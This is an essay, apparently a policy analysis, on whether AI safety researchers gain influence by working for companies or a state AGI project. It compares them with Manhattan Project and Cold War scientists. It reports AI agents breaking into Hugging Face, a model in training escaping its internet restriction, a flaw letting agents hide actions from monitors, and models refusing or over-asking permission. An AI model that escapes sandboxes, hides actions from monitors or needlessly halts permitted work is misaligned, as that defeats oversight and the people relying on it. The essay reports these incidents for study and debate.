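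OpenAI also went on developing the model. It planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying system, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Seven weeks later, Willison (2026) compared a new model, Astra 6.2, with Anthropic's latest and quoted a tester's complaint that Astra 6.2 had stopped two hours into building a video-game level to ask which of two obscure file names to use. Perhaps OpenAI had made the model too quick to ask for permission, though one complaint is weak evidence.

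Both companies also paused some training in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

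On September 20, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused work again, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it tightened its security and directed teams of its own agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed that too, but the reviewers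 hadn't checked the fix.

Safety staff clearly contributed to these pauses, for example by building the monitor that caught the model in 15 minutes and arguing that its alerts should be read. But most of the pauses came after an accident, when the danger was already obvious to managers. OpenAI's two pauses also add up to only about a month and didn't cover all of its work. The earlier calculation of how much of its lead a state project would need to sacrifice has a row in which companies give up one month. OpenAI's record is close to that row, which is the most favorable to a state project.

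### Methods that outlive the argument

Some safety staff have had more influence by inventing techniques than by winning arguments. Training a model on people's choices between pairs of answers is now standard across the industry, and the method came largely from researchers worried about alignment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could write a formula that scored backflips well, so a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the trick from about 900 of these choices, made in under an hour.

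OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising and later for following instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used a similar method.

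People dispute whether this was good for safety. The method made models more helpful and less offensive, but it also turned them into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which attracted money and competitors. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that it had sped up AI only a little because companies could have reached similar products by other means. A researcher who disagrees with him has reason to worry that her best idea might be the one that speeds up the project most.

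Reading a model's written reasoning is a more recent example. Since late 2024, many models have worked through hard problems on a scratchpad before answering, and safety staff check the scratchpad for signs of cheating. In 2025, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve this way of seeing how AI makes decisions. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Balesni and Korbak then joined OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI staff used the scratchpads to work out how hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face.

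They had less success protecting the method. That summer, some researchers at AI companies discussed designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to rule out designs that would hide a model's scratchpad from people, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI released the model that month.

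Pachocki agreed with the researchers about the danger, and OpenAI says it supports an industry-wide commitment. Each company is therefore in Ana's position and would keep its models readable if it could trust the others to do the same. Persuading one employer might not be enough, even if the researcher has very good access to its leaders.

### Staff who organise

Safety staff can also pressure managers by threatening to leave or embarrass them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that this works because companies need a small number of very good researchers, many of whom feel free to criticise their employers online. Competition has driven pay for a few of them to hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep such people.

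Staff can point to results. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which is based on internal Slack messages, credits employees. Researchers also told Curi that they had helped turn OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the change to what the company saw in its own technology. Its executives were also facing a public backlash and had come to expect some regulation anyway, so the company may already have been changing its position when staff pushed for it.

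The largest effort was "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed it, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing". By mid-September, after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, both Altman and Amodei were using the term.

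Remarkably, one employee's phrase became two chief executives' stated policy within months. The petition probably helped, but so did the Hugging Face attack, which illustrated the same argument more vividly. METR's investigation of that attack helped persuade Coxon to resign. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation and had argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. His influence therefore reached his own chief executive through an outside evaluator and a rival's employee.

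#### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in early October. It suspected them of leaking details about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had been working on the METR investigation. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him. Balesni and Korbak say the company gave this as one reason for dismissing them. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, which she says she did by mistake and reported at once.

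All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. They say they never received a written explanation. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns" and refers to a breach beyond what the researchers' letter describes. Without the company's evidence, an outsider can't tell who is right.

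The dismissals may affect colleagues regardless of who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning those who remained that they could be next. The three addressed their letter partly to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up after Superalignment closed. The company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that it agreed with the letter about keeping models readable. Around the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticised its attitude to risk.

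#### The November warnings

By late November, several of the sources who told Mills that some models were too dangerous to release also feared that their executives would choose profit over safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

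Politicians responded within a day or so. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Going to a reporter gave staff who had failed to persuade their managers another way to put pressure on them, but it is also a bad sign about their influence inside the companies. Two dozen people probably wouldn't have done it if they were satisfied that their managers listened.

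### Why the public record misleads

Resignations make news, but prevented harms usually leave no trace. If a tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses and her colleagues retrain it before release, outsiders may never hear about it, or may see only a line in a system card. If her manager overrules her and she resigns, journalists will call her. In February 2026, several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, and their departures became national news (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*), but nobody reported on colleagues who won an argument that week.

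This can distort the record a great deal. Let *w* be the share of arguments that safety staff win, *a* the chance that the public hears about a win, and *b* the chance that it hears about a loss. Among the arguments that become public, the share that staff lost is

(1 − *w*)*b* / [(1 − *w*)*b* + *wa*].

Suppose safety staff win 70% of their arguments, and the public hears about 2% of the wins and 20% of the losses. Losses would then make up about 81% (0.06 / 0.074) of the arguments the public hears about, so staff would seem to lose most of the time.

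Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies like to announce decisions that make them look responsible, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's old exit agreements, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, may have kept some defeats quiet. Many people who lose an argument stay and say nothing. Some dangers go unnoticed by everyone, including the safety team.

It's therefore more useful to look at why safety teams won or lost particular arguments than to count their successes and failures, which is a poor way to estimate influence. Knowing the reasons, a researcher can ask whether they would also apply in a government project.

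### What would carry over to a state project

Commercial pressure might be weaker in a government project. Leike blamed products, and a project with no customers would have no product launches to compete with safety research for chips. But safety research would still compete with the next training run, and with the armed forces once they started using the models. If private investors shared the profits, as Harris and Harris suggest, there would be product launches too.

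Congress could also make a promise about computing power that is much harder to break than OpenAI's. It can set aside money for a stated purpose, and federal law generally forbids agencies to spend it on anything else. If Congress reserved a fifth of the project's computing budget for safety research, officials who used that money for a bigger training run without permission would be breaking the law. An inspector general could check the accounts. But officials would still decide what counted as safety research, and they might include work on making a weapon follow orders more reliably.

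Other sources of influence look weaker in a state project. The testers of GPT-6.1 Astra had an obvious chance to object before the company launched it, but a project that kept its models for its own use might never have a launch. A model could move gradually from training into a military planning office, with no set point at which anyone had to decide whether to use it. Companies may lose this checkpoint too, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated reserving future models for internal use.

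Competition for staff also helps researchers at companies. Leike joined Anthropic the month he left OpenAI, and Schulman soon followed, so OpenAI lost their skills to a rival. If one project absorbed the main companies, people who resigned would have nowhere comparable to go, and their leaving would not strengthen a competitor. They would also find it harder to explain why they left, because officials could prosecute them for describing secret results.

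On the other hand, security clearances might make each researcher harder to replace. The government would turn away many foreign staff and wait months for checks on everyone else, so a manager who lost a cleared alignment expert couldn't quickly hire another. The expert might therefore have more private leverage than she had at a company, but only as long as the project still needed people for her kind of work.

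An example with invented numbers shows how these changes could balance. Suppose a researcher at a company makes 20 serious objections a year and wins 10, three of them because managers fear that she or her colleagues will leave or go public. Of the 10 she loses, she loses five because of product deadlines. In a state project, she would lose the first three as well, but might win some of those five. She would need to win three of the five to do as well as before, so she would have less influence if political deadlines replaced more than two of the product deadlines.

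A project required by its founding law to beat China would face many political deadlines, so I expect a safety researcher would win fewer arguments for slowing down there than at a company.

Safety teams' useful methods would probably carry over best to a government project. A general wants to know that a model will stay within its orders and report honestly on what it did, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would worry him at least as much as they worried OpenAI. A researcher who could fix such faults would get chips and attention. She would have much less reason to expect anyone to listen if she said a working model shouldn't exist.

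If the project ran through contracts with AI companies, company staff might continue to challenge some of their employers' decisions. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, so staff have already influenced a company's dealings with the government. But Anthropic was then free to refuse a deal, and it needed its researchers to accept whatever it signed. Once a company had agreed to build AGI under official direction, its managers could truthfully tell employees who objected that the company no longer made the decision.

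## Judging inside influence from scientists in state service

The scientists who built the atomic bomb worked under an arrangement much like the one Harris and Harris propose. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, under a government contract. The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory, whose physicists built the first nuclear reactor. General Leslie Groves of the US Army directed the project, and the scientists had no vote on what to do with the bomb. Several tried to influence that decision anyway, and their attempts are some of the best evidence a safety researcher has about working on a dangerous technology for a state.

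Scientists had a lot of influence over the decision to start the atomic bomb project. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was much too low, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was possible, and the British then helped persuade the Americans. Officials were less receptive to advice to hold back than to this advice to hurry.

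### The decision to use the bomb

By the end of 1944, American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler had decided against a crash effort in June 1942, so the fear of a German bomb that drew many scientists to the Manhattan Project was mistaken. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in December 1944, and the work continued. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds before the bomb was used.

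Around the same time, the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's consequences. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that the scientists should finish the bomb before the United Nations held its founding conference, so that the delegates would know what kind of weapon they had to control. This convinced Wilson, but the scientists didn't control what the delegates would hear. The conference ended in June 1945, and the public learned about the bomb in August, when it destroyed Hiroshima.

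By May 1945, the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work and had more time to think about politics. That month, Szilard tried to see President Truman to warn him about an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought a display of the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee to advise him on the bomb. On 1 June, it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Eleven days later, the physicist James Franck arrived in Washington with a report that he, Szilard and five Chicago colleagues had written. They predicted that the United States would lose the trust it needed to prevent an arms race if it attacked by surprise, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations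 in a desert or on a barren island. Officials told Franck that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with them.

The committee's four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, also considered a demonstration. On 16 June, they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. People who discussed the idea worried that the bomb might fail in front of its audience, or that Japan might move Allied prisoners to the site. The advisers added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

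In July, Szilard and 69 others at Chicago petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which meant through Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the order to drop the bomb went out, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The Army then classified the petition, which stopped Szilard from publishing it.

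The Chicago laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists that month. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration in Japan" and then another chance to surrender before full use. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, 11% wanted a public demonstration and no military use, and 2% wanted to keep the bomb secret. So 85% preferred something gentler than what happened, but an official who counted a military demonstration as an attack could combine the first two groups and report that 61% supported using the bomb on Japan.

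The objections had to pass through the people whose plans they threatened, and they arrived late, so a researcher could blame the channel for their failure. She could avoid some of these problems by getting a written right to take her concerns directly to the project's head or to Congress. But better access might not have made the petition succeed. The four scientific advisers who did have access disagreed with the objectors, and Truman wanted the war to end quickly.

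Scientists could also have affected the bomb by refusing to build it. An essay in Common Dreams says the lesson of the Manhattan Project is that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a political responsibility. That is true of scientists acting together. If half the scientists at Los Alamos had left with Rotblat, the bomb would probably have been late, and Japan might have surrendered first. But secrecy made it hard for scientists at different sites to find out who agreed with them, and most did not want to leave.

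### Civilian control of atomic energy

Scientists had much more influence once they could speak in public. In October 1945, the War Department sent Congress the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers help run atomic energy in peacetime and threatened scientists with prison for breaking secrecy rules. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it, but many of their younger colleagues were furious. They formed associations at Chicago, Los Alamos and the other sites, and these soon merged into the Federation of American Scientists. Physicists with no lobbying experience went to Washington and explained atomic energy to politicians and reporters.

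Some White House officials also disliked the bill. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced another bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. From January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, controlled the laboratories and the bombs they made.

It helped that the scientists were famous and hard to replace, that the war was over, and that many of them could go back to universities. They were also asking for a rule on who would be in charge from Congress, which had to pass some law anyway. A safety researcher might have a similar chance when Congress drafts the founding law of an AGI project, before she has signed a secrecy agreement.

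The law established civilian control, but after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress also made its secrecy rules very strict, with the death penalty possible for the worst offences. Civilian control did not restrain the weapons buildup either. The United States had fewer than 300 nuclear weapons in 1949 and over 18,000 in 1960, and the civilian commission's laboratories designed all of them.

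### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 law also gave scientists a formal role advising the commission through a General Advisory Committee. Its members could see secret information, and Oppenheimer was its first chairman. In 1949, the committee had to advise on whether to pursue a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a question much like one an AGI project's safety staff might face. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and Edward Teller and other physicists wanted the programme. A hydrogen bomb could be hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

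The eight members who met in late October all advised against the programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But nobody had shown that the existing design would work, and making its fuel would use up reactor capacity that could produce plutonium for ordinary bombs. They also objected on moral grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States never to build it, and hoped this would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon, and thought each side could detect the other's tests without inspectors.

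The commissioners agreed with them by three votes to two. But Teller had supporters in Congress and the armed forces, and Truman asked three senior officials for further advice. When they met him on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and the meeting lasted about seven minutes. He announced the same day that the work would go ahead.

The committee had nearly everything Szilard had lacked, including a legal role, agreement among its members, access to the secrets and three months before the decision. This makes it the most discouraging case for a researcher who thinks she would be heard if she had the right position. It's also the closest case to a state AGI project founded to beat China, because the president was deciding whether to hold back while a rival might not.

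The advisers could have been wrong, though. Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb by 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb. Truman was right that the Russians could build one, but nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

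The technical part of the committee's objection disappeared in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the programme and later called the idea "technically so sweet" that he couldn't argue with it. The first test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. An AI safety researcher who argued for a delay because nobody knew how to align a model could similarly lose her main argument if someone found a method, perhaps one that only seemed to work.

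The officials who disliked Oppenheimer's advice also punished him for it. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and its charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commission upheld that decision in June 1954. Later weapons advisers knew they could lose their clearance for giving unwelcome advice.

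### The test ban

The partial test ban of 1963 was a more successful case of scientists using official channels. President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. A major obstacle to a ban was the fear that the other side would test in secret, and scientists could investigate whether such tests were detectable. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and some ships could detect all but small explosions.

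Teller and his allies then pointed out that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The argument about detection lasted for years. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where cheating was easy to detect. It allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before. Still, much less radioactive fallout reached the public.

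The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout had made the American and Soviet governments want a test ban treaty. The scientists contributed by working out which parts of it each side could check. Safety researchers could do the same for an agreement with China, for example by showing how to tell from outside whether a data centre was training a frontier model. They could do some of this work from a university.

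*Strange Stability* (2026), a review of a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, gives a less flattering picture of Cold War science advisers. In Wilson's account, experts gained money and power by advising the government, and publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Much of their research was funded under a doctrine of "development without deployment", which let scientists oppose deploying a weapon while they continued to work on it. A safety researcher on a state project could easily reach a similar compromise, for instance by helping to build a dangerous model on the understanding that nobody would use it. Hammond's proposal to train such models only for study depends on that understanding.

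### The government AI institutes

Governments already employ AI safety researchers, but to test models rather than build them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Geoffrey Irving, now its chief scientist, led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining in April 2024. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he worried safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought governments could help companies coordinate on caution, because market forces constantly push companies to prioritise speed.

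He also thought technical work close to policy was even more understaffed than the rest of safety research, especially at senior levels. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice. He admits he also had a more personal reason. Safety work in a company also speeds up AI, and this made him uneasy, although he thinks the benefits are often worth it.

Irving was trying to recruit people when he wrote this, so he had little reason to mention frustrations. Someone who agreed with him might still turn down a state AGI project, because Irving's relief came from working for an organisation that doesn't build frontier AI, and a state project would bring back the trade-off he had left.

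The institute's record so far is respectable. In May 2024, it reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of every model in its first published tests, and it publicly released Inspect, its testing software. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Irving's work there is on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He credits the institute with a central role in the commitments that companies and governments made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul.

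Companies have acted on some of its findings. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop its products from helping to make biological weapons. It also said the American institute had found flaws that could let an attacker take control of computers ChatGPT's agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A fix like this costs a company very little. Neither institute has the legal power to stop a release, so their record contains no case like that of 1949.

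On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In this case, at least, the scientists' research on losing control of AI continued despite the change in political language, and that July the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

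The American institute has had a much harder time. It began as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's preferences, was hired to lead its safety work. In February 2025, the institute's first director left, and reporters learned that NIST planned to cut hundreds of recently hired staff, including many at the institute. That June, the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* described this as a change in focus from "safety" to "innovation".

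In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center. Burns had tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one at OpenAI, and later worked at Anthropic. He lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Washington Post's account that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the government was in a legal dispute. But in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) cites sources close to the department who said it had simply decided to go in another direction while he was still completing his entry paperwork.

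His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the post was still vacant in November. By then the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings the AI industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

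The center still does technical work. It partnered with Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center also published assessments of Chinese models earlier in 2026. But the White House left it out of a cybersecurity initiative that July, a sign that it had been sidelined, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

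The two institutes started within months of each other, did similar work and tested some models together. Most of the difference between them now comes from their governments. A researcher considering a state project should therefore care more about whether its protections could last under an unfriendly minister or president than about how good its first scientists are. Burns had the technical background that a safety researcher might hope would bring influence, and he may have lost the job because of it.

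### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute that may have led to Burns losing his job is the clearest recent case of a government responding to a developer's safety conditions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By then the military depended on the models to some extent. They ran on its classified systems, and it reportedly used them in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

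On 3 March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws instead of carrying out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. These laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work, usually because someone might sabotage them or use them to spy. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

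Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

Anthropic lost its second challenge on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that the person needn't mean any harm. The judges also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. They accepted that the department hadn't followed the procedures the law required beforehand,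 but called this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority was persuaded by the Pentagon's evidence that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for officials to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes. The majority also thought that Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic couldn't access the model afterwards. By this reasoning, training an AI to refuse illegal orders, one of the proposed safeguards against a coup, could make it a security risk, which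 should worry alignment researchers.

The Pentagon has a fair argument. Elected governments are supposed to decide how armies fight, and a supplier that can veto an operation has a power no voter gave it. Soldiers also need equipment that works when they expect it to. But the government could have just bought from someone else. Instead, it chose a label that threatened Anthropic's business with other contractors, which the company says cost it billions of dollars.

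The outcome is still uncertain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The company has survived the dispute, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, the most any company has raised that way.

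This case is weaker evidence about a state AGI project than it might look. Anthropic's two conditions limited what the military could do with a model that worked. A safety researcher would more often ask for time to find out whether a model worked at all, and generals have their own reasons to want that. In June, officials also blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, until the commerce secretary said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Officials can therefore be cautious when they see the danger themselves, but they were much less willing to accept limits set by someone else.

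Anthropic also had protections that a researcher inside a state project would lack. It could refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue and sell to other customers.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

All of the older cases come from nuclear weapons, and AI may not go the same way. Rebecca Gibbons warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Policymakers like these comparisons, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

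Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, which is that both technologies can give one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does harm when a government fires it, whereas a released model does harm later, through whoever misuses it. There is also no nuclear equivalent to selling a powerful, general-purpose technology to the public.

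This difference matters less for a state project than for a company. If the project kept its models secret and only officials used them, a few people would decide what to do with them, as a few people did with the bomb in 1945. The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to working on such a project than to AI in general.

The government started and ran the bomb project and understood the science behind it, as an article in Mint points out, but neither is true of AI. A government that took over AGI would depend on company researchers who already had their own methods, colleagues and opinions, and it would have few experts of its own to check their advice. Those researchers would probably have more bargaining power at first than the scientists at Los Alamos did. But a government that couldn't judge the advice might go with whichever expert promised the most.

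The most important difference is in understanding. In 1942, Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it couldn't, because the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, later recalled that they would have stopped the project if they hadn't been able to rule this out. Nobody knows whether Groves would have agreed to stop, because the calculation ruled out the danger.

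Safety researchers can't do a calculation like that for AGI. At best they might estimate that the next model had a 10% chance of escaping control, and another expert might say 1%. Officials could dismiss such an estimate more easily than a proof. But whether an AI will obey its makers is a technical question, so officials couldn't tell a researcher that her opinion was outside her competence, as Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers said of their own opinions in 1945. Her advice would matter most if the project had rules, set in advance, for what had to happen when the experts disagreed. Without such a rule, a president who wanted to go ahead could do what Truman did in 1950 and ask whether the other side could build it too.

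## Weighing the legitimacy a researcher lends the project

Officials can use a researcher's name even if they ignore her advice. If a senator asks whether the project is safe, its director can answer that some of the world's best alignment researchers work there, and the senator may not think to ask how often he listens to them. Legitimation is the trust or approval a project gains because respected people take part in it, and it counts against joining when the project doesn't deserve that trust.

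### Safety work as endorsement

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against building AGI, argued against safety jobs at AI companies in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). He said that looking serious about safety helps the companies lobby politicians, win customers and recruit idealistic people to make their models more capable. His argument depends heavily on his belief that nobody can invent general safety methods as fast as companies are scaling up their models. If he is right, safety staff mostly make a company look safer, but if their work does make models safer, the company deserves some of the trust it gains.

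80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, was listing jobs at AI companies at the time. One of its staff told a reader named Ellen that working at such a company could be the best step for some readers, even outside the safety teams. Another reader asked whether the listings had a halo effect, giving the companies some of 80,000 Hours' good reputation. If so, a researcher's former colleagues and advisers could also lend a project legitimacy by congratulating her on joining it.

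A third commenter thought refusing would achieve little, because someone less skilled and less worried would take the job and "the safety-washing will still be done, just marginally less effectively." Ellen replied that refusing shouldn't be treated as one person's decision because, like a protest, it works better when more people take part. If a whole community stopped supplying staff, the public might notice. Ellen would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people take the jobs.

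His plan works only if outsiders can tell an excellent alignment team from a mediocre one. Few senators could, so a project that lost its best applicants might get worse at safety and look just as good. But the reply that someone else would take the job is also incomplete, because a replacement may have a famous researcher's skills without her reputation. Researchers therefore lend the project legitimacy mainly if politicians or journalists have heard of them. An unknown tester adds almost none by herself, though a few hundred might add a lot.

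### What changes when the developer is a state

A company that looks safe attracts customers, and politicians have less reason to restrict it. A state project might have few customers, and the officials who could have restricted it would be running it. It would need money, though, so the trust of the legislators who voted on its budget would matter most.

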